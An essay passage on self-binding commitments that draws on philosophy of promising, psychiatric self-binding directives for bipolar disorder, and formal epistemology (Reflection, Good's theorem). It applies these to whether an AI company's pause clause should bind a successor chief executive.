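These accounts all look for a defect in the later self. Bagchi's *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) instead treats changing one's mind as normally a sign that one is still thinking. People commit themselves with limited knowledge and limited powers of reasoning, so if they keep thinking, they should expect to revise some of the values on which they acted. Being an agent includes being able to act on the new assessment, a capacity Bagchi calls persistent agency. A bond that prevents this takes away some of the agency that made the bond worth having. She also notes that other people see only a sudden change of behavior, though the reasons may have been accumulating for a long time.

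Bagchi is answering Dori Kimel, a legal philosopher who defended promising against a similar worry. Kimel argued that autonomy mainly concerns the large, lasting matters in a life, which promises help people to control, whereas changing one's mind mainly serves spontaneity. He also observed that people can add conditions to their promises, and that a friend ought to release them from a promise that turns out badly. Bagchi replies that people change their minds about large matters too. Conditions protect the later self only if the earlier self thinks to include them, which somebody with no doubts will not do. The conditions also cannot be too broad, because a promise to collect a friend from the airport unless one decides that the friend isn't worth the trouble is hardly a promise.

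Drafters of a pause clause face the same choice. They can allow an exit so broad that the clause binds nobody, or they can list exceptions that cover only the cases they have thought of.

Bagchi's account of persistent agency does not go so far as to untie Ulysses. She grants that binding oneself is also an exercise of agency and that people sometimes break promises out of plain temptation, so the freedom to revise must be weighed against the value of the bond. But she thinks an apparent failure of will often reflects an old ambivalence. That may be true of the friend who would prefer to stay at home, but it fits Ulysses poorly, since he heard nothing in the song that rebutted Circe's warning.

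### When the later self has learned something

The hard case is a later self who has learned something that does answer the earlier self's warning. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why the earlier self may have been unable to learn it in advance. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise, and some also change what they care about. Becoming a parent may do both. Paul's best-known example is an imaginary offer to become a vampire. Friends who have already changed say that life is wonderful, but they cannot explain what it is like. The human cannot judge by imagining it, and the friends' enthusiasm may only show that vampires enjoy being vampires. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

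Both selves' claims to authority are open to doubt. A young woman who bound herself never to have children could not claim to have weighed everything that a mother knows. A mother who is glad of her choice has that knowledge, but motherhood also helped form the preferences she judges with, so her experience alone doesn't prove her right.

Research shows that people can be very wrong about how they would feel living with a disability or chronic illness. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported in *The Disability Paradox* (1999) that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed described their quality of life as good or excellent, though outsiders tend to assume that such lives are miserable. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods on handheld devices for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the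 healthy group's, though the healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much unhappier.

A healthy person who signs away treatment in case of paralysis may therefore be relying on a false forecast. The patients might instead have lowered their standards, but this is less likely to explain their hour-to-hour mood reports than their overall judgments of their lives. Adaptation is also incomplete. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in long-running German and British surveys and found lasting falls in life satisfaction after they became disabled. The earlier self therefore tends to be too gloomy but is right to expect some loss. Even Dworkin observed that people are not the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered, which is one reason he did not base precedent autonomy on their ability to judge those interests.

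Varying one case shows how learning differs from other changes of mind. Suppose a woman signs a refusal of long-term ventilation, and later asks doctors to keep her on the machine. In one version, she has spent six months on it as a trial and found that she can read, argue with her sister and follow the news. She remembers why she refused and can say which of her fears turned out to be false. In a second version, she has a high fever and can't recall having refused. In a third, she understands everything, but her son needs her pension and visits every day to plead with her to stay on the machine.

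A request made in a fever may well pass with the fever, and she may return to her earlier view if her son stops pleading. But what she learned in six months will still be true whoever is in the room, and she could have given much of it to her earlier self as a reason to change her mind. So it makes sense for an enforcer to wait for the fever to pass, or to speak to her without her son, before deciding whether to hold her to the document.

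The method has two weaknesses. Some of what she learned may be impossible to convey to anyone who hasn't lived on a ventilator, so the earlier self might reject a good reason because she could not appreciate it. Learning and pressure can also occur together. She may have discovered that life on the machine is tolerable in the same months that her son was pleading, and her discovery could be true even though it suits him. Dworkin's competent Jehovah's Witness is also hard to classify, because when he begs for blood he may be yielding to fear or finding out that he never believed as firmly as he thought.

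### A successor is someone else

All these arguments rely heavily on the assumption that the same person is on both sides. The woman on the ventilator remembers signing the refusal and can ask whether it still expresses her wishes. The new chief executive of an AI company did not write the pause clause and may never have agreed with the people who did. Parfit noted that most of us do not think our commitments bind our children, and he used this to suggest that they might not bind our distant later selves either. Even a single successor in office is in the same position as the children, though the consent of whole generations raises further questions.

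Dworkin's argument for the authority of Margo's directive does not extend to the drafters. It depended on her having lost the capacity to govern her own life, and a successor who wants to lift the clause is usually competent. Treating disagreement with the drafters as a form of impairment would assume the point in dispute.

Franklin-Hall's test fares better, but it needs an addition. When a person binds herself, the test compares two statements of her will against values she still holds. When drafters bind a successor, they must also show that she shares the values the clause is meant to serve. They might point to the company's stated mission, or to what she said on taking the job. Suppose the new chief executive accepts that avoiding a catastrophe comes before winning a market, and disputes only whether the tests measure a real danger. The board can then ask whether the clause or her proposal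 better serves that shared aim. A chief executive who thinks a small risk of catastrophe is worth taking to stay ahead of a rival is still in command of herself but has different values. To bind her, the drafters need a reason why their values should govern the office. Her having taken the job knowing about the clause may be part of that reason, but it doesn't show that she shares the values behind it.

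## Psychiatric directives that overrule a later refusal

Psychiatry has the closest thing to a working Ulysses contract between two selves of one person. Many people with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania, a state of relentless energy and lost inhibition in which they may spend their savings or let strangers into their homes. Between episodes they are usually well and can remember what happened. In a self-binding directive, such a patient consents in advance to treatment they expect to refuse during a future episode. Doctors and other professionals, who already have legal power to detain people, enforce the directive.

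### One patient's directive

*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is the first published case report of somebody using such a directive. The patient, called Jessica in the report, was a widowed mother of two in her fifties who had lived with bipolar disorder for decades and had been hospitalised four times, once involuntarily. She was about to start a new job and did not want to lose another one to mania. She also knew that when manic she tended to stop taking a drug that calmed her, because it made her gain weight.

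An independent facilitator helped her write a first draft. She then met her psychiatrist and a relative to finish it, but they noticed that her mood was very low. She could still make decisions about her treatment, but she had trouble imagining that she would recover, so they postponed the meeting until she was better. In the finished document, she listed her signs of mania, such as spending a lot, not sleeping and inviting random people into her life. She asked to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic", and named the drugs she was most likely to accept. She also described how she behaves when she can no longer make decisions about her care. The psychiatrist recorded that she had decision-making capacity when she wrote the document. She told an interviewer that staff should follow the plan even if she contradicted it later, because it was "me being my best friend".

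Jessica's document could not require anyone to detain her. In England and Wales, two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a specialist social worker, must agree that detention is necessary and lawful. In the document, Jessica asked for that assessment at a stage she had chosen and described for the assessors what her illness looks like.

In late 2022 she became manic. At first she stood by the document and made plans with the staff. As the mania worsened she rejected it, arguing that she had been depressed when she made it and that her present wishes should count instead. Her argument was reasonable and partly true, but the document recorded her depression, her recovery and the psychiatrist's assessment, so the staff could check what she said. They detained her. Almost a year later, when she was well, she told the researchers that staff should follow the wishes she had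 expressed when well. She kept the self-binding part and revised some of the rest. For instance, the assessment had frightened her, so she asked that next time the police come only if necessary.

At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica during the crisis, but only two mentioned using the document, even though her record had an alert instructing staff to read it. Both had worked in a team with psychiatrists from the research project. Most of the staff therefore did not know what she had asked them to do. The researchers chose her case partly because it showed self-binding clearly, so it cannot be used to estimate how often directives work.

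Self-binding directives are easy to confuse with two related documents. A patient can write and sign an ordinary psychiatric advance directive alone. A joint crisis plan is an agreement that the patient and the treatment team both sign. A self-binding directive is also made jointly, but the patient consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment and cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances it was written for, as Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. One document can combine these elements. Jessica's, for example, also contained an ordinary advance refusal of electroconvulsive therapy.

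### Before or after capacity is lost

The main dispute is about when a directive should take effect. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty admissions. During one episode he lost everything in his flat, and somebody took his car. His early signs include fast speech, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. His family can usually tell when an episode is starting, and they warn his doctors. But at that stage P refuses treatment and seems in control, so he does not meet the criteria for compulsory treatment until much of the damage is done. When he is well, he asks for compulsory treatment as soon as an episode begins, "even if I seem to still have some control".

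On Gergel and Owen's model, when these signs appeared, the team would first offer P the treatment named in the directive. If he refused, they would assess his decision-making capacity at once, using the directive as evidence. If he lacked capacity, they would detain him and treat him as the directive recommended, unless new clinical information justified a change. A tribunal or court would oversee this in the usual way. If he still had capacity, he could refuse treatment and revoke the whole directive, even though these signs had appeared.

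Gergel and Owen's argument depends on how capacity fluctuates in bipolar disorder. People typically lose it as mania builds and regain it as they recover, often within about a month. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 percent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. These patients can often reason fluently, but they tend to lose the awareness that they are ill and the ability to apply what they know to themselves. When manic, P may believe he is an inspired scientist who has read every book ever written, including those of the future. Early in an episode, though, a doctor meeting him for the first time might find him perfectly coherent. The directive would let that doctor compare how he is now with how he was when he wrote it.

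For the same reason, Gergel and Owen think the usual comparison with weakness of will is misleading. Someone struggling not to spend their Christmas savings wants to spend and to save at the same time, and can be reasoned with. During mania, they argue, a person cannot recall their ordinary values in a way that would hold them back.

This still may not give P what he wants. The 97 percent figure comes from people already in hospital, so it does not show that patients have lost capacity by the time the first signs appear. If P can still decide at that point, a directive that takes effect only once he loses capacity gets him only a quick assessment. Some writers have therefore wanted directives to apply earlier. Gallagher, whom Gergel and Owen quote, thought the defining feature of a Ulysses clause was that the patient could not revoke it even while technically competent. The case for applying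 directives earlier is strongest when the worst harm comes early.

Early signs of mania look a lot like ordinary behavior. Gergel and Owen discuss a Dutch directive that authorized six weeks of detention and treatment for a woman if she showed any two of eight signs, including unusual spending, buying presents and inviting people to dinner. A healthy woman planning a birthday party could show two of them. If doctors wait until P loses capacity, he may lose his belongings again, but if they act on signs alone, they will sometimes detain a person who is only in a good mood. Much depends on how well an assessor can distinguish mania from a good mood in the first few days, and there is little research on that. Gergel and Owen do report that assessors agree closely about capacity when they use a structured method in settings where mania is common.

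### Borderline personality disorder

People with borderline personality disorder have intense, fast-changing emotions and often strong impulses to harm themselves. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) discusses patients who come to emergency units in Stockholm and agree to enter hospital only if the doctors detain them, because they do not trust themselves to stay otherwise. Swedish law does not provide for this, but most psychiatrists in the researchers' earlier studies recognized it. These patients ask in the middle of a crisis to be bound for the next few hours or days, whereas Jessica had weeks to think and talk to her family.

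Lundahl and colleagues accept compulsory care for people who lack capacity and would benefit from it, but argue that neither condition is reliably met here. In their view, most of these patients can follow an argument and weigh up treatment even in a crisis, and strong emotion alone does not remove capacity. They also do not accept that the wish to be safe must be more authentic than the impulse to self-harm. They suspect that people call the wish authentic because they prefer its consequences.

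Lundahl and colleagues also doubt that detention helps. Clinical guidelines advise against long hospital stays for this group, and they found no evidence that admission prevents suicide. When staff take over, patients lose a chance to learn to manage a crisis themselves, and they may learn that threatening suicide is a way to get help. The researchers concede that nobody knows whether a single night's detention does the same harm.

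The doubt about benefit is harder for a patient to answer, since her consent cannot make an ineffective treatment work. A woman who had found several short admissions helpful would have a better case than the average patient, but staff would still have to hold her while she was competent to refuse. Lundahl and colleagues allow that such contracts may be acceptable in mania, where people do lose capacity.

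### What the law allows

The Netherlands has had specific legislation on self-binding directives since 2008. According to Gergel and Owen, patients' organizations had pressed for it because the existing law made people wait until they were dangerous. A new law on compulsory care replaced the 2008 legislation in 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) sets out the new law's requirements. The patient must be at least 16, must have capacity, as assessed by an independent physician, and must write the directive with their mental health professional. The directive must state when compulsory treatment should begin, what it should consist of, how long it may last and what would end it.

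Few patients have written a self-binding directive, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the ordinary route to compulsory care under the new Dutch law, which critics have called a "bureaucratic monster". An independent psychiatrist examines the patient, a care manager drafts a plan, a prosecutor petitions a civil judge and the judge decides. Authorization based on a self-binding directive can take more than four weeks, according to Scholten and colleagues, but a patient may go from first signs to full crisis in days. Safeguards against detaining patients too early can therefore prevent them from getting the early treatment they asked for. Some of the same researchers have proposed that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours of a joint request from the psychiatrist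 and a person the patient trusts.

Dutch law favours people who ask for treatment over those who refuse it. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* points out that doctors can override an advance refusal if the patient has a mental health condition, poses a risk of serious harm and meets the other criteria for compulsory care.

In Germany, section 1827 of the Civil Code makes advance directives binding, including in psychiatry, and patients can use them to consent to treatment as well as to refuse it. But under section 1832, any treatment against a person's present wishes must meet the general criteria for compulsory treatment. Patients can therefore choose a treatment in advance, but they cannot relax the criteria for imposing it.

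England and Wales have no law on self-binding either. Jessica's document relied on one statute that recognizes advance statements about care and another that governs detention. Parliament has since passed the Mental Health Act 2025, which will require health bodies to tell patients about advance choice documents, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). Section 44 of the Act, *Help and information for patients*, defines these as written statements of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about admission or treatment, for a time when they lack capacity. A patient could use one to ask for early admission, as Jessica did. But the section only obliges health bodies to provide information and help as they consider appropriate, and does not let patients authorize their own detention. It also does not help someone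 in P's position who still has capacity.

The section was not in force when the Act became law. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists a few other sections that took effect in February 2026 and gives no date for the rest. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, expects the first major phase of reform in 2028. Until then, patients who want to bind themselves have to use Jessica's workaround.

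### What patients and staff think of it

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey of patients. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people with bipolar disorder completed it. Seventy-seven percent of respondents thought self-binding was a good idea and 10 percent did not. The researchers analyzed the reasons that 565 respondents gave in their own words.

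| View of self-binding | People giving reasons | Most common reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| In favor | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (89% of this group) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems with writing or applying it (97%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems with writing or applying it (51%) |

Only 13 percent of the supporters mentioned practical benefits such as making sure they got treatment. Most of them did not regard their decisions when ill as sound. Among the opponents, 40 percent thought that a person's views when ill can be perfectly valid. One wrote that mania made them happy and productive, that their depressions were far more destructive, and that a psychiatrist would probably press them to agree to go to hospital for both. This person holds the same view of mania when well as when manic, so a directive against mania would bind them to the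 psychiatrist's view and would not be self-binding.

The support is probably overstated. Only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers as well as patients. The question began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. It also asked about respecting a care plan during an episode without mentioning detention. Many supporters knew what detention was like, however, since 36 percent of those who gave reasons had experienced it, compared with 25 percent of the opponents.

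*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports problems that came up in interviews with 21 people in the Netherlands, including seven patients who had a legally enforceable directive and 13 professionals. One patient recalled that her sister had called to warn the staff that she was becoming ill. The staff had seen her the day before and thought she was fine, but within a few weeks it was clear that her sister was right. Another patient had asked for medication immediately on admission, but the ward heard about her directive only a week later.

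In interviews and a discussion, Potthoff and colleagues asked 22 people in Germany, including patients, relatives, professionals and researchers, about an arrangement that German law does not provide. One professional was afraid that a relative in the middle of a family quarrel might produce the directive and say it was time to use it. A patient wanted several doctors, not one, to decide whether someone had lost capacity. The example of the Dutch sister shows why staff should listen to relatives, but the German professional's fear is a reason not to give them the final decision.

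Van Melle and colleagues report that British focus groups with ten patients, three relatives and 19 professionals raised similar concerns about pressure and misinterpretation. Scholten and colleagues compared research from the three countries and found that people worried mostly about practical matters. Professionals lacked time and often did not know that such directives existed. The availability of beds was a particular worry in the Netherlands and Britain. In 2021, Britain had only 0.34 psychiatric beds per thousand people, about a quarter of the German figure.

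Few of the people interviewed for the Dutch study raised the philosophers' doubts about whether an earlier self has authority over a later one. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that these doubts do not apply in practice. That goes too far, because all the patients in the study had a directive, and patients who object to being bound by an earlier self are unlikely to sign one. The researchers themselves warn that their sample was probably favorable.

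### What the trials tested

The main randomized trials tested ordinary directives or joint crisis plans, not self-binding directives. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. All had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of both, and had been compulsorily admitted to hospital in the previous year. Half received an advance directive form that covered treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. They were also offered help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness. The other half received usual care and could write a directive if they wanted.

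Over the next year, 27.0 percent of the first group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 percent of the control group. The proportions with any psychiatric admission were much closer, at 35.7 and 39.9 percent, so some people who would otherwise have been forced into hospital may have gone voluntarily. It is hard to tell how much the directives themselves contributed. Only 107 of the 196 people in the first group completed one, 29 used it in a crisis, and staff complied with it in 22 cases. Talking through the illness with a peer worker may also have helped.

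Results for joint crisis plans are mixed. In a trial of 160 people in England, Claire Henderson and colleagues reported in 2004 that 13 percent of those with a plan were later subject to compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27 percent of the control group. In a trial of 569 people published in 2013, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues found almost no difference, with 18 percent in the plan group and 20 percent in the control group. Gergel and Owen note that many teams in the larger trial had not set aside time for the plans, or had held the meetings without all the relevant staff. A 2019 meta-analysis of five trials of advance statements, cited by Tinland and colleagues, found that the statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25 percent on average.

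We can learn little about self-binding from these figures, and they may measure the wrong outcome. P wants an early compulsory admission, so if his directive worked exactly as he hoped, a trial of this kind would record it as a failure. A fairer test would compare how much harm people came to during an episode, how long they stayed ill, and whether they were glad afterwards that someone had overruled them.

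### Why binding can be justified here

The best reason to respect P's request is that he has been through about twenty admissions. Unlike the healthy people who misjudged life on dialysis, he has been both well and ill, and he has had the compulsory treatment he is asking for, which he says he hates. Someone who has had one episode or none would be guessing. Repeated episodes also give patients practice that most people who bind themselves lack. One of the Dutch patients said she learned more each time she fell ill and could then make her directive more specific.

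Patients also need protection against mistakes in their directives and against people who might misuse them. An outside assessor can offer some of this protection if they act quickly and have read the document. A time limit matters too, because it means Jessica loses only some weeks of freedom if the assessors are wrong about her. Unlike Margo, whose directive would have let her die, Jessica can rewrite or cancel her directive once she recovers.

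Jessica's approval afterwards is further evidence, though it would be weak on its own. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what became known as the "thank you" theory, which holds that compulsory treatment can be justified if the patient recovers and is then grateful for it. But the treatment itself might produce the gratitude, and studies that Stephenson and colleagues cite suggest that approval varies between countries and circumstances. Jessica's case is stronger because she also asked for the treatment before the episode. Approval also comes too late to guide the people deciding whether to detain someone. They can rely only on what the patient said after earlier episodes, which is another reason why a history of several episodes matters so much.

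Overruling a refusal is easier to justify in psychiatry because the ill self usually knows no more than the well one about whether treatment is needed, and in mania often knows less. There are exceptions, such as when a drug has started causing a new side effect or the directive is out of date. Jessica's claim that she had been depressed was another, and the staff could look into it without letting her decide the matter. By contrast, the chief executive who asks to lift a pause clause does know more than its drafters, and since she is not ill, nobody can wait for her to recover and then ask what she really wanted.

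## When to trust what a later self will believe

The drafters of a pause clause can ask in advance how far to trust the beliefs of a future chief executive who will ask to lift it. Philosophers have mostly studied this question for a single person deciding how far to trust an opinion she expects to hold next year. If she will hold it only because she has learned more, she seems to have no reason to resist it now or to bind herself against acting on it later.

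### The Reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defended a rule that he had proposed in 1984 under the name Reflection. On this rule, one's present degree of belief should match the degree of belief one expects to have later. With P for a person's present probabilities, Pₜ for her probabilities at a later time t, and A for any claim, the rule is:

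P(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x

The vertical bar means "supposing that". Supposing that she will be 70 percent sure of rain by tomorrow morning, she should be 70 percent sure now. If she does not know what she will think tomorrow, her probability now should be an average of the ones she might have then, weighted by how likely she is to have each.

Van Fraassen illustrates the rule's appeal with a weather forecaster who says one evening that the chance of rain is 50 percent and will issue an update at eight the next morning. Someone reads the forecaster's training manual and finds that his procedures will bring the figure below 20 percent whatever data arrive overnight. A listener deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer to have the morning forecast or, failing that, a good estimate of it, which the evening forecast plainly isn't. So a person's present opinion should at least lie within the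 range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. Van Fraassen had once relied on a betting argument, that anyone who breaks the rule will accept a series of bets certain to lose money, but by 1995 he no longer wanted the rule to rest on that argument.

Drafters, like forecasters, can hold a probability that conflicts with what they expect better-informed people to believe later. Suppose they put the chance that a future model is dangerous at 30 percent, but are sure that their successors will put it below 20 percent whatever the tests show. They then have to lower their own figure or explain what will distort their successors' judgement, because expecting to disagree with their successors is not itself a reason to distrust them.

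*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and Waldorp, 2025) derives a closely related rule from ordinary probability theory. Thinking about evidence that might arrive does not provide any, so a person's probability before a test should equal the average of the probabilities she would have after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test is right 80 percent of the time for dangerous and safe models alike. There is a 38 percent chance of an alarm, which would raise the probability of danger to about 63 percent, and a 62 percent chance of no alarm, which would lower it to about 10 percent. The weighted average is still 30 percent. Drafters who trust their successor can therefore expect her to change her mind, but not to become less worried on average.

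### Drugs, dinners and Sirens

Critics soon thought of cases in which people should not trust their later selves. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects their examples. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tomorrow should not become 99 percent sure today. In William Talbott's example, a woman eating spaghetti expects that she will later forget the meal and know only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection implies that she should now be only 10 percent sure she is eating spaghetti.

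Ulysses looks like another counterexample. As van Fraassen reads the story, Ulysses thinks steering for the rocks would be a disaster, but expects that once he hears the song, he will think it would bring peace and happiness. Van Fraassen kept the rule, arguing that some of these cases involve no later opinion at all. A person in a coma has none, and someone who talks in her sleep or repeats what a torturer dictates is not giving hers. If the song reduces Ulysses to that state, he has no later opinion to match.

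If Ulysses will still be in control of his thinking, van Fraassen appeals to his integrity. Van Fraassen's example is a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and who learns that his own diet will have this deficiency for five years. The scientist should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons, and be suspicious of any new sympathy for materialism he notices in himself. He should not predict that he will become a materialist as he might predict that his hair will turn grey.

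This reply works best for extreme cases. Van Fraassen admits that fear, fatigue, alcohol and infatuation are harder, and wonders about a diner who has drunk heavily and speaks confidently of driving home. Commercial pressure is also a harder case, since a chief executive under pressure can still read a report and argue about it. The appeal to integrity is also much weaker for a successor, who is not bound by the drafters' resolutions.

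### Correcting for a distortion one can foresee

Briggs instead proposes Qualified Reflection, a limited version of the rule. It requires a person to match her later belief only if she is certain that she will update by conditionalization and that the evidence she updates on will be true. Under conditionalization, the standard account of how to learn from evidence, a person who learns E should then believe A exactly as strongly as she used to believe it on the supposition that E was true. LSQ violates the first condition if it spoils her reasoning and the second if it gives her false evidence. Forgetting dinner violates the first condition.

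Hardly anyone can be certain of both, so Briggs adds a correction, called Distorted Reflection:

P(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x − D

D is the amount by which the person expects her later belief to exceed what her evidence will support. If she expects to believe too little, D is negative. In Patrick Maher's example, a woman is 90 percent sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that if he says heads, she will be certain of it. If he says heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows and a 5 percent chance that he has guessed correctly. Her evidence will therefore support only 95 percent confidence in heads, so D is 0.05. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, D cancels the whole effect of the drug, and the person should keep her current belief about flying.

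On this account, trust comes in degrees, and errors that cancel out don't reduce it. Briggs discusses Rational Joe, a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who sometimes gives his evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, with no tendency either way, so his D is zero. A successor's fallibility is therefore not enough reason for drafters to discount her opinion; they also need to expect her errors to favor release.

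Another of Briggs's examples shows how hard D can be to estimate. An agnostic expects that if she enrols at William James University, where all the professors think people can choose what to believe, she will become 90 percent sure God exists. The university might ruin her standards of evidence, teach her to notice evidence she used to miss, or do some of each. Three years of running an AI company could affect someone's view of the danger in the same ways.

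In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) argues that Briggs's correction does not go far enough. She discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Paris, then sees that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Her instruments do support her conclusion, so a perfect reasoner would keep it. But if the pilot plans to reason perfectly, she may misread a dial without noticing. Horowitz reports Miriam Schoenfield's argument that a cruder plan may be better, such as suspending judgement about every calculation made at that height. The pilot can follow this plan even if her reasoning is impaired. Schoenfield compares it to the way people who are always late plan to leave earlier than they need to.

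Horowitz thinks such plans model deference well but learning from evidence poorly. Someone deciding how far to trust a later self should use everything she knows about the later situation, including things the later self may not realise. The drafters know, for example, that a successor is unlikely to ask for release unless stopping has become expensive, so they should treat her request as made under pressure, even if she feels calm when she makes it.

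Bradley (2020), in *Bayesianism and self-doubt*, considers what the later self should do. In another of Christensen's examples, a scientist is confident on Sunday that if an experiment gives a certain result, her theory is true. On Monday she gets the result, but also learns that someone has put a drug in her coffee that disrupts judgements about what explains what. Bradley argues that a person who thinks her judgement has deteriorated should return to her earlier starting opinions, as she should if she had lost her memory. The scientist also has to distrust her memory, because otherwise she could rely on what she thought on Sunday.

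A note written on Sunday would have solved her problem. A pause clause can serve as such a note because it records what the drafters thought a given test result would mean. But Bradley's advice helps only people who suspect their judgement is faulty, and a chief executive who thinks she has recognised a false alarm may not suspect this.

### Why free information should help

If the later self will use her evidence well, the earlier self does best to leave her free to use it. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given a little evidence and another given a lot. On one theory of probability both figures are correct, and Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to rely on the second when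 betting. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published related arguments in 1931.

Good compared choosing an act now with making a free observation first. With Aⱼ for the possible acts, Eₖ for the possible results, and U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the expected value of an act given a result, the two values are:

Choosing now: maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) U(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

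Looking first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ U(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

Someone who looks at the result before choosing can pick the best act for each possible result, whereas someone who chooses now must pick one act to cover them all. The person who looks first can still pick that same act every time, so looking first is never worse on average, and it is better if some possible result would make her prefer a different act.

Suppose that pausing a safe model does 10 units of harm, releasing a dangerous one does 40, and the right decision does none. Pausing is then better whenever the probability of danger is above 20 percent. With no test and a 30 percent chance of danger, pausing does 7 units of harm on average (0.7 × 10) and releasing does 12 (0.3 × 40), so the best choice is to pause. With the test that is right 80 percent of the time, a sensible person pauses after an alarm and releases after a quiet result. False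 alarms then do 1.4 units of harm on average (0.14 × 10) and missed dangers do 2.4 (0.06 × 40), for a total of 3.8. If the test were right only 60 percent of the time, a quiet result would still leave a 22 percent chance of danger, so she would pause whatever the result, and the average harm would be 7, the same as without the test.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* lists the assumptions of the proof. The later self must conditionalize on what she learns, choose the act with the highest expected value, and have the same basic desires as before. The information also must not spoil any of the options, as a plot summary spoils a crime novel. London and Mohseni (2025) note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that free information can also do harm through other people's responses to it. For example, a company that discovers a dangerous ability might prompt a rival to look for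 the same one.

Ulysses does not meet the conditions on the later self. Depending on how one reads the episode, he comes to believe falsely that landing is safe, or he comes to value the song above his life. A successor could likewise misjudge an alarm, or understand it perfectly and care less than the drafters did about the danger. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) illustrates the problem of differing aims with a numerical example in which one person controls what a second person learns before the second acts. The first expects a value of about 0.71 if the second learns nothing and zero if the second learns everything, because better information helps the second choose what the first dislikes.

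A change in values is not always a bad sign, however. London and Mohseni prove, in a counterpart of Good's theorem, that people generally gain by working out what they value before they act. The proof assumes that people do not already expect this reflection to make any option look better or worse than it does now. Drafters therefore have most reason to worry about a change in values or beliefs when they can predict its direction.

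Trying to keep misleading information from a later self can backfire, as Kitano and Yanagita (2026) show in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*. They model a voter who wants to judge a candidate only on policy but knows that scandals will sway her later. She could mute the news, but other reports might still reach her. If she has never looked into the candidate's conduct, a misleading report could turn her against a good candidate who has done nothing wrong. When scandals weigh heavily enough with her later self, the safest plan is to find out about them in advance. She may still reject a good candidate over a real scandal, but a misleading report can no longer turn her against an innocent one. The result assumes that she prepares for the worst report that could reach her. For similar reasons, a board might give a chief executive a verified account of a rival's progress rather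 than hope she hears no rumours.

Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, reports a theorem by Huttegger that connects Good's result with Reflection. Under certain assumptions, a person expects a change in her beliefs to improve her decisions if and only if she satisfies Reflection towards the new beliefs. The theorem concerns decisions in general, so where Reflection fails, she can expect the change to make some decisions worse, but it may still improve the one she faces. Whether to trust a distorted successor with a pause therefore depends on the probabilities and payoffs in the particular case.

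### What distortion costs

With the same losses and test, a clause that required a pause regardless of the evidence would lose 7 on average, while a free successor who heeded the test would lose 3.8. Suppose instead that she explains away some alarms and releases the model, and that she is as likely to dismiss a true alarm as a false one. Explaining away every alarm would add 9.6 to her average loss through dangerous models and subtract 1.4 through safe ones, a net increase of 8.2. If she explains away a share q of the alarms, her average loss is therefore 3.8 + 8.2q.

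At q = 0.2 she loses about 5.4, so the drafters should still leave her free. The fixed pause does better once q passes about 0.39, and Briggs's correction gives the same threshold. Suppose a successor who has explained away an alarm puts the danger at 10 percent, just as she would after a quiet result. If q is 0.39, drafters who hear her say 10 percent should treat it as 20 percent, the point at which they themselves would want to pause.

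The threshold also depends on how much the successor can learn:

| Accuracy of the test | Average loss if she heeds it | Share of alarms she can explain away before a fixed pause does better |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.7 | 21% |
| 80% | 3.8 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 58% |

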